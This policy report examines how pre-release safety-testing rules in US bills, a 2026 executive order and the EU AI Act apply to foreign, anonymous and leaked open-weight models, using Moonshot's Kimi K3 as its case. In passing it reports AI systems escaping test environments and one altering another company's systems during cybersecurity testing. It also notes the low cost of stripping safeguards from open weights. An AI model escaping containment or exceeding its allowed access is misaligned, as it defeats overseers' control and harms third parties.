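# Enforcing pre-release testing on foreign, anonymous and leaked open-weight models

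## What testing rules require and which releases escape them

Pre-release testing means evaluating an AI model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, before the public gets access to it. A testing mandate is a law that requires this, usually of the developer, the company or person that trained the model. Such a law is easiest to enforce on a large company with offices in the country that passed it, and much harder to enforce on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because some of their developers are abroad, some uploaders are anonymous, and some models are put online by thieves or leakers.

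### Weights and publication

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. The weights hold nearly everything the model has learned, and the program that runs them is short by comparison and often public. So anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access to its answers. They can then watch for misuse, correct a fault for every user at once, and cut off a customer. A developer that publishes the weights loses these abilities, because each copy runs on somebody else's machine. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), calls a model open when its weights are free to download, use and modify. Few developers publish the training data and code as well. The weights are mostly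 stored on model hubs, which are websites that host models for download. The best known is Hugging Face, an American site, and ModelScope is a Chinese counterpart.

Publication is practically impossible to reverse. If a hub deletes a model, people who have already downloaded it can still repost it or build on it, and many do. A derivative is a model made by altering another model's weights, for instance through further training or through quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on its hub in August 2026. Between 180 and 210 new ones appeared every day in the first seven months of that year, or roughly 40,000 in total.

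A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can alter them and may be able to remove the refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee, which investigated Chinese open-weight models with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimated that stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese model would take a few thousand dollars of computing. Evaluators therefore have to test a published model without its refusals to learn what malicious users could do with it. An earlier report on open weights by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, concluded that restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open-weight model, because removing it entirely from circulation afterward may be impossible.

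### What a mandate requires, and of whom

Congress has not passed a general testing mandate, but three bills would create one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations of advanced models and let the government block a dangerous one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before release, which amounts to a licence. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from three House members, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally. Most of its provisions would start only after 18 months.

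An older bill, from September 2025, explicitly counts open-source release as deployment. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a high threshold of training compute could not deploy a model without taking part in the federal programme, and would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request.

The state laws already in force in the US are milder. Those in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act, however, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The US government has also sometimes got what it wanted by asking. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration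 had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, treats this as de facto government approval of releases. Such requests carry weight with OpenAI because its offices, staff and many of its customers are in the United States.

### Three kinds of release that do not fit

All of these schemes assume that the developer is known, that the regulator can reach it, and that it chooses the release date.

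Testing rules assume that officials can reach the developer, and this assumption can fail even when the developer is known, if it is abroad. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in late 2026. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the largest open-source model in the world by number of parameters. American officials know who made the model and where the company is, but they lack the kind of power over Moonshot that they have over OpenAI.

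The House committee cites an American developer's finding, in September 2026, that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own. It did so about as well as the American model Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous to offer to the public only five months before. The committee argues for an American alternative to Chinese models, but it also relies on CAISI, the government's model-testing body at the US standards institute NIST, which rated the Zhipu model the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, but the listing did not stop the company from publishing the model.

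When a model's uploader is anonymous, the regulator has no one to hold to a testing rule. One example is Miqu, which an unidentified account posted in January 2024. Hugging Face (2026) found that independent or unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that many of them quantise, adapt and repost other people's models. Most of these developers are probably easy enough to identify, but a rule that covers only known companies still leaves a large share of distribution untouched.

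Someone may also publish weights against the developer's will, as happened to Meta's LLaMA in 2023. A duty to test before release is never triggered in these cases, because the developer did not decide to release the model. A rule that requires tests before internal deployment, like the SAFE AI Act's, would at least cover models that leak after their developers start using them internally, but weights stolen during training would still be untested. The classes can also overlap. Miqu, for example, turned out to be a leaked model from the French company Mistral.

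### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law separates the power to make rules for conduct abroad from the power to enforce them there. The usual starting point is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The court left states wide freedom, however, to apply their own laws to events outside their borders. The United States can therefore pass a law that orders a laboratory in Beijing to submit its models for testing. States often legislate this way, usually on the ground that the foreign conduct has effects at home.

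American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce is not clear enough. The September 2025 bill prohibits deployment "in interstate or foreign commerce", so it is arguable whether it covers a release that happens wholly abroad. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says the bill applies to such releases.

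Better wording cannot by itself make a testing rule enforceable abroad. American inspectors cannot enter Moonshot's offices in China, and Chinese courts have no duty to collect an American fine. Courts generally refuse to enforce foreign penal judgments, and China does not extradite its own citizens. The country that made the rule can only use what the developer has or wants there, such as bank accounts, a subsidiary, staff or paying customers. A laboratory that only posts a file on a website may have none of these.

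Regulators then have to look for a chokepoint, a company that the release or its use must pass through and that domestic law can compel. There are five candidates.

- The host, usually a model hub, stores the file. NTIA raised the possibility that the government could require such platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. Earlier downloads stay where they are, and so do mirrors, copies at other addresses.
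- The inference provider runs the model on its own or rented machines and sells access to the answers. It matters most for the largest models, which few people have the hardware to run.
- The cloud company rents out the machines. It may not know which models its customers run on them.
- The deployer, a business or public body, uses the model in its own product or work, and often has a regulator already, as a bank does.
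- The buyer pays for a product with a model somewhere inside. A government that buys for itself can simply write a condition into the contract, provided it can find out which model it is getting. The House committee warns that people can rename a model and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin.

### Two different aims

Testing before publication and testing before domestic use serve different purposes, and arguments about foreign models often confuse the two. Testing before publication is meant to keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's hands, including those of criminals and foreign governments. It requires the cooperation of whoever holds the weights before they are public, which for a Chinese model means the Chinese developer. Testing before domestic use is meant to protect the people and businesses that rely on a model from problems such as hidden faults or poor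 security. It does not require the developer's cooperation, because CAISI or any competent laboratory can download the public weights and examine them. The law only has to bind domestic hosts, providers, deployers and buyers.

Requiring tests before use does not stop attackers, who can ignore the requirement. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committee, relying on public reports, writes that the attacker used a Chinese open-source penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A Korean rule about which models Korean banks may deploy would not have stopped this. So the claim that domestic law cannot reach Chinese models is close to right for stopping attackers but mostly wrong for controlling what domestic institutions deploy.

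A strict rule for domestic developers can also backfire if users switch to foreign models that nobody had to test. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Schiff, senators argue that the administration's unpredictable handling of American releases strengthens the incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight models. This effect is plausible but unlikely to be the main reason for adoption. The House committee attributes adoption to cost, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance, and Chinese models took the lead in downloads about a year before the letter.

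### How widely people use Chinese models

*The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models through Hugging Face downloads and other measures, dates the Chinese lead over American models to the summer of 2025. By March 2026 Chinese models were more than 400 million cumulative downloads ahead. Hugging Face reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in the year before its spring 2026 review.

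Other totals are larger but harder to compare. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. However, *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade-promotion council, CCPIT, says the 3 billion is a cumulative total across all platforms, while the Google and Meta numbers cover only Hugging Face in 2026. Counted the same way, Qwen had about 2.045 billion, still nearly five times Google's total. China's industry ministry gives an even larger figure of more than 10 billion downloads worldwide for all Chinese open models, reported in People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). These counts measure different things, so only comparisons within a single count are of much use.

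Download counts are also a poor guide to which models a testing mandate is meant to cover. Hugging Face reports that people download smaller models far more often than very large ones, and that automated systems further inflate the counts for small models.

Paid and free traffic is better evidence about the large ones. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) reports that six of the top nine models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models, were Chinese in the week ending November 22, 2026. Those six processed 111.16 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and the three American models in the top nine processed 19.21 trillion. A year earlier, the platform's weekly total was 7.18 trillion tokens, and only one Chinese model was in the top nine.

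OpenRouter's figures cover only its own traffic, though. They exclude the services that developers sell directly, which is how the leading American companies do much of their business, so the Chinese share of all AI use is surely lower than 53%. They also exclude models that companies run on their own machines, which understates the Chinese share. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source can measure that use. The House committee found that Chinese models were already widespread in the American economy and that much of the use was hard to track. Its investigators had to request documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, to learn which models each company was running.

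## American testing rules and the Kimi K3 release

Kimi K3 is a good case for judging American testing rules because Moonshot released it openly. The company announced the model under its own name, giving American officials ten days' notice, and published the weights on the date it had given. No rule in force let officials require a test before release, and the bills that would have required one offer few ways to make a company in Beijing comply.

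### The release and the alarm

Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 17, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), the company described it as the world's largest open-weight system, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and said it performed close to Fable, a leading model from the American company Anthropic. Three days later Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) explains that a company in that position might give its model away so that other organisations can run it on their own machines, which lets K3 spread further than Moonshot's own capacity would allow. On July 27 Moonshot released the weights for anyone to download, fine-tune and deploy (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot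 AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

Part of the alarm over K3 was about the US lead in AI. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. The day after the weights came out, Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, described an argument in Silicon Valley over whether to ban Chinese open models and growing concern in Washington about the pace of Chinese AI. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI makes its money mainly from closed models. The timing added to the alarm. On June 12 the Commerce Department had applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which made them temporarily unavailable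 to the public, and a month later a Chinese company was offering a comparable model for free.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that senior members of the administration had also become more vocal about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They regard it as theft when Chinese laboratories distill American models. Some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions in response, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) by Mark MacCarthy, a technology-policy scholar at Georgetown University.

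A testing mandate would not have addressed most of these concerns, including distillation and lost market share. But there was also a safety concern. MacCarthy notes that cybersecurity researchers had seen K3 escape its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. Pre-release testing is supposed to find that kind of behaviour.

### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), six weeks before K3 appeared. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, uses these benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

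The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The framework is meant to let agencies, banks or hospitals find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers get the same model.

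The order does not mention open weights or foreign developers. It covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, before the 60 days had run out, so there was no framework for it to join. Defenders' only head start was the ten days in which people could use K3 through Moonshot's own service but could not download it.

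The order puts more pressure on American companies than its wording suggests. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, find no penalty for not taking part, but warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. The Center for American Progress regards the export controls on Anthropic, which came ten days after the order, as an implicit threat to every later release. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 came two weeks after the controls.

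None of this pressure works well on Moonshot. It is not competing for federal contracts, and the Commerce Department cannot use export controls to hold back a model that is already in China. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and that China "doesn't care about that."

### The exemption for open weights

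On August 4 the administration briefed leading AI companies on the finished framework. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) cites two sources for the claim in its title.

Accounts differ on whose open models are exempt. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describe an exemption for open models made by American companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three sources for an exemption that covers open models generally and is not limited to American ones.

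Ramkumar also reports that only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities are expected to submit them under the framework. K3 is neither closed nor American, so it would not have been tested under either account.

The difference could matter more after a release. Axios reports a clause under which nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models once they are released. If the clause covers Chinese models, it gives some reassurance to American companies that build on K3. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", and that officials were separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models. One idea considered earlier was an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and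 accepted liability for breaches.

Outsiders cannot settle the question because the White House has not published the framework. In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked for it to be published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News reported that month that the text was still secret (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the range of models the framework covers among the things outsiders could not establish.

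### Should open weights be exempt?

The White House has not explained the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two likely reasons. A government review of a model's safeguards would achieve little, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. The administration also wants American companies to publish more open models, so that users abroad have an alternative to Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said the administration is very interested in ways to build American open-source AI. Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association had also campaigned for open models, arguing that they let small companies compete and adapt AI to specialised uses.

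MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to exempt them from review, because publishing the weights is a business decision that does not make a model safer. MacCarthy's best example is Meta. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access during cybersecurity testing, through a vendor's configuration mistake, and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, the government would review the new model only if Meta kept it closed.

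MacCarthy's answer to the point about removable safeguards, that closed models can also lose theirs through fine-tuning or distillation, is less convincing. Customers fine-tune a closed model on the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse the job, and a distilled copy is usually weaker than the original. A better answer is that evaluators can test a model with its safeguards already removed. If the result is alarming, the developer of a closed model can still sell it behind filters, but the developer of an open model does not have that option. The ease of removing safeguards is therefore a reason to test open models more thoroughly.

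The competition argument is harder to dismiss, because a review takes time and would delay American developers but not Moonshot. But the exemption also helps Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

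MacCarthy accepts that a review would be ineffective without a ban on open models that fail it. The usual objection is that a ban would stop only legitimate American users, since everyone else can download the file within minutes of its release. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns, pirated copies and child sexual abuse material even though some people still obtain them, and that most people would need a site like Hugging Face or a large cloud company to obtain or run a dangerous model. American law can reach both, though people could still use mirrors and private machines.

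The comparison works for ordinary misuse, where making something harder to get reduces the harm roughly in proportion. It is weaker for the worst cases, where one determined group with one copy may be enough to cause the harm.

MacCarthy argues that the real enforcement problem is offshore companies and facilities, whether their models are open or closed, and proposes cooperating with China to address it. American and Chinese police already work together against online scam centres and child-abuse networks, and talks on AI safety were due to start in September. MacCarthy would also make compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market, partly as leverage in those talks. This condition would affect Moonshot's subscription sales more than its release of free model files.

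### Three bills applied to K3

Congress could replace the voluntary framework with a legal duty. Three bills have detailed enough terms to apply to K3.

| Bill | Who has duties | Threshold | What triggers them | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938), Hawley and Blumenthal | Developers, including companies that substantially modify a covered system | More than 10^26 training operations | Deployment, which includes open-source release | At least $1 million a day |
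| Secure A.I. Development Act (S.5061), Warner | Providers of frontier models | Dangerous capabilities, with no compute or revenue line | Introducing a model into interstate or foreign commerce | At least $100,000 a day, after seven days' notice |
| FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan | Developers operating in interstate or foreign commerce | More than 10^26 training operations, plus revenue and spending tiers | Deploying a new model, or later releasing its weights | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

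Whether two of these bills cover Kimi K3 depends on how many operations Moonshot used to train it, which only Moonshot knows. The 10^26 operations in the table are the individual calculations a computer performs during training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token of training text. Many large models activate only a small share of their parameters for any one token. Moonshot's 2025 model, Kimi K2, had about a trillion parameters, activated 32 billion at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations.

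If K3 activates the same share of its parameters and trained on the same amount of text, its main training run took about 8 × 10^24 operations, a twelfth of the threshold. If it activates all of them, the run took 2.6 × 10^26 operations. Moonshot probably used more text this time, and later rounds of training add to the total, but it is quite possible that K3 falls below the threshold despite being one of the most capable open models in the world. The FRONTIER Act would let regulators raise its threshold as training becomes more efficient, but not lower it.

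#### Hawley and Blumenthal

Of the three, the September 2025 bill summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 2938* covers open weights most clearly, because it counts open-source release as deployment. The Energy Department would run the testing programme, using attacks at least as strong as those real users use to bypass safeguards. Developers would have to take part, but the bill sets no pass mark. The department would have to send Congress proposals for standards or licensing within 360 days.

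If K3 is above the threshold, Moonshot would have had to join the programme before July 17, when it began selling access. It would have owed at least $1 million for every day it stayed out. The bill has no special provision for foreign developers, so Moonshot could argue that it does not cover a release made wholly in China.

The definition of a developer may matter more in practice, because it includes anyone who substantially modifies a covered system. An American company that heavily retrained K3 and sold the result might therefore have to take part. The government could enforce the requirement against that company, but the Energy Department would be testing K3 after its publication.

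#### Warner

Senator Mark Warner's bill avoids the compute problem by covering a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public health, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). A board at NIST would choose the technical evaluations. The modification wording suits open-weight models, since anyone can modify them, and K3 would be a likely candidate for coverage.

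The provider would have to give the NSA the weights and the software needed to run them at least 21 days before introducing the model into commerce. For K3, the deadline would have been June 26. PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* adds that the provider would have to enter the model in a public registry. In September, Warner proposed in another bill that access be given 45 days before release, which would have moved K3's deadline to June 2.

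A Chinese laboratory seems unlikely to send an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and the bill gives it little reason to. The NSA could not block the release and could only share guidance, which the provider could ignore. King & Spalding notes that the bill does not explain how companies would take part in a classified review. That gap would be a particular problem with a company in Beijing.

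The enforcement clause is poorly suited to published weights. The Attorney General would have to give seven days' notice, during which the provider could withdraw the model and avoid the fine. Moonshot can take K3 down from a hub, but it cannot withdraw the copies other people have made. The fine continues for as long as the model remains available without the NSA's guidance, so for K3 it could continue indefinitely.

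Much would depend on who counts as a provider. If the term includes American companies that sell access to K3, the bill could work quite well as a rule about domestic use. Such a company would pass the public weights to the NSA and wait 21 days before offering the model. If the term means only the original developer, the bill would not apply to those companies.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in a draft dated July 22, requires the least before release. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report on it by the day of deployment. The report covers matters such as intended uses, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment the developer made under its safety framework. But only "large" developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must have a framework.

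Even this test might not cover Moonshot. The bill counts money spent "in interstate or foreign commerce", and in American law foreign commerce normally means trade between the United States and other countries. Salaries paid to engineers in Beijing may not qualify, so Moonshot could spend billions and still be required only to publish a web page.

Large developers must assess each model against their own risk thresholds and use the results to decide whether to deploy it, which is a kind of testing requirement. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed outside verifier, which reports at least every six months. These reports are not tied to release dates, so a model could come out between them.

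The bill explicitly counts releasing a model's weights as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that first sells access and later publishes the weights, as Moonshot did over ten days in July, would therefore have to report twice.

It also gives the Secretary of Commerce the power, after a model's release, to suspend its development, deployment or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension would last 45 days provisionally, then for renewable periods of 90 days. Unless the order says otherwise, the suspension would extend to versions that someone has fine-tuned, quantised, pruned or merged with another model, and to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. In principle, one order would cover thousands of derivatives.

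An order takes effect when the government serves it on the developer, and China does not accept foreign legal papers by mail. The order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts "in concert or participation" with them. That phrase resembles the federal rule on injunctions, which courts generally do not extend to independent parties. An American cloud company that offers K3 under an agreement with Moonshot would probably be bound, but a company that downloaded the weights in July and has never dealt with Moonshot probably would not.

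One clause could work in Moonshot's favour. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal agency to restrict a frontier developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other method. If K3 is above the threshold, the Commerce Department could no longer use export controls against it on that ground, though it could still act for other reasons, such as espionage.

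### Collecting a fine from Moonshot

If Moonshot ignored one of these laws for a year, the minimum fine would be $365 million under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and about $36 million under Warner's. An American court with jurisdiction could enter judgment even if Moonshot never appeared. The government would then look for Moonshot's property in the United States, including money that Americans owe the company, such as subscription income held by an app store or a payment processor.

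That would work up to a point against the paid service, but not against the weights, which people download for free. The company could stop selling to Americans and still publish models that Americans use. Since other companies run K3 on their own machines, it would lose less by leaving the American market than an ordinary software exporter would.

An unpaid judgment is still a nuisance for a company that may one day want an American subsidiary, investors or a stock-market listing. The FRONTIER Act also provides for up to ten years in prison for wilfully violating an emergency order, and executives could be arrested when they travel abroad. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at America's request. But these threats work slowly, and only on people who expect to need something from the United States. They would not have delayed a release that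 Moonshot had scheduled ten days ahead.

### State laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would not have required an outside test of K3 either. Under both laws, developers describe their own assessments and need no approval to release a model. The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but states, like the federal government, have trouble collecting from a company with no American assets. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing such duties on developers, but states could still regulate companies that use AI and set conditions on what state agencies buy.

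### Where the bills stand after the elections

None of these bills has become law, and the November elections left little time for them. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. LegisLetter lists no action on Hawley and Blumenthal's bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. PRIA lists Warner's S.5061 as introduced, with no cosponsors, and King & Spalding judged in July that it was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. The FRONTIER Act was introduced by August but has not passed.

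Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported in October that Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on an AI bill without Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Cantwell instead published a set of principles, which contain no legislative text. Under them, NIST would write safety standards that must address open-source models, and government and outside testers would examine frontier models continuously. A committee aide said that members would work out how to enforce the principles as they turned them into a bill, and that enforcement could include civil or criminal penalties.

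## The EU AI Act and models published outside Europe

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is debating. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models for dangerous abilities. It applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, so a laboratory in Beijing can have the same duties as one in Paris. The Act is less strict than a licensing system, because developers run the tests themselves and don't need approval to release a model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, and does so through a unit called the AI Office.

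### When an upload reaches the EU market

The Act puts its duties on a model's provider, which is usually the developer. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge.

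The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it reads these definitions. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether a model took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Any current chatbot model easily meets both criteria. Ways of placing such a model on the market include uploading its weights to a public hub for download in the Union, selling access over the internet, offering it through a cloud service and building it into a phone app. When a company uploads its own model to a hub, the provider is the company, not the hub.

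A model is placed on the EU market when it is first made available there, whether through paid access or downloadable weights. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 from July 17, ten days before it released the weights, so if Europeans could subscribe, it placed the model on the market on July 17.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the phrase "on the Union market" leaves room for argument, since Europeans can reach almost any website. The Commission refers readers to its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law, under which an online offer must be aimed at buyers in the Union, not merely accessible to them. An English-language page on Hugging Face with a worldwide licence probably meets this test. A laboratory that posted its weights only on ModelScope, with instructions in Chinese, would have a better defence, even though Europeans could download the file just as easily. The supply must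 also be part of a commercial activity. Moonshot gives weights away as part of its business, but a hobbyist who uploads a model for fun may not be a provider.

### Which models count as posing systemic risk

The Act's evaluation duty applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models available. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

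The European threshold is a tenth of the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal and FRONTIER bills, and the difference probably matters for Moonshot. Kimi K2, at roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, falls below the European threshold. K3 is probably above it, since even the lower estimate is four-fifths of the threshold before counting later rounds of training. A Chinese analysis of the Act, 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), warns that frontier models with 70 billion parameters or more always carry the full duties. The Act has no such rule, and K2 seems to fall below the threshold despite having about a trillion parameters.

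A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan computing before a large training run, so the notice can fall due before training starts. The provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot cite its safeguards as evidence, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risk. This position is sensible for open-weight models because anyone can remove their safeguards.

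The Commission can also designate a model itself if the provider failed to notify it, or if a model below the threshold turns out to be as capable as those above it. Failing to notify can also bring a fine. A panel of independent experts can prompt the Commission to act. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

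The Commission could designate an efficient Chinese model as posing systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 floating-point operations. But the resulting duties would start only when the Commission informed the provider, and by then the weights would probably be public. One criterion for designation presumes that a model has a high impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. This fits open weights poorly, because people who download a file do not register with its developer. Benchmark results, another criterion, are easier to get, since the AI Office can download the model and run the tests.

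### What an open licence excuses

A provider that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or write documentation for companies that build on the model. If it is outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because the weights reveal little about either.

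According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, none of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. The exemptions reward transparency, since anyone can inspect a published model's architecture, which makes some of the paperwork redundant. But publication does not show whether a model can help someone build a chemical weapon, and it makes the damage harder to limit if the model can. Providers must therefore evaluate models with systemic risk even if they release them under an open licence, whereas the White House exempted open models from its voluntary review.

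Many open-weight models would not qualify for the exemption. The European Commission rejects licences that forbid commercial use, ban redistribution or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require such an agreement above 700 million monthly users. The Commission accepts narrow restrictions on dangerous uses.

### A representative in Europe

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains that providers outside the EU must appoint, in writing, a representative established in the Union before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

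Appointing a representative gives the Commission an address in the EU, so it does not have to serve legal papers in China. The Commission still has no access to the developer's money, because the fines fall on the provider and the representative may be a small law firm. A laboratory that ignores the Act will not appoint a representative, and one whose open-source model falls below the systemic-risk threshold does not need to.

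### Developers that exclude the EU

A developer can avoid these duties by keeping its model out of Europe. Tencent, for example, has published several of its Hunyuan models under licences that do not apply in the EU. Such a model may still reach the EU as part of someone else's product, and the guidelines include a rule for that case.

If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a product that it sells in the EU, the developer is normally the model's provider, even if it had no dealings with anyone in Europe. The only exception is when the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for sale there. The company that sells the product then becomes the model's provider.

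虎嗅网 reports, for example, that the German company Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing products through their life cycle. As long as Alibaba has not excluded the EU, Alibaba is responsible for the model and Siemens for the software.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a model the size of K3 on Hugging Face, under a licence that bars use in the EU, and a firm in Valencia ships it in a travel app. The laboratory has probably done enough to exclude the EU, but the Commission could argue that it should also have blocked European downloads, and the guidelines do not settle this. If the exclusion holds, the Spanish firm is the provider of a systemic-risk model that it did not train, and it has all the obligations the laboratory would have had.

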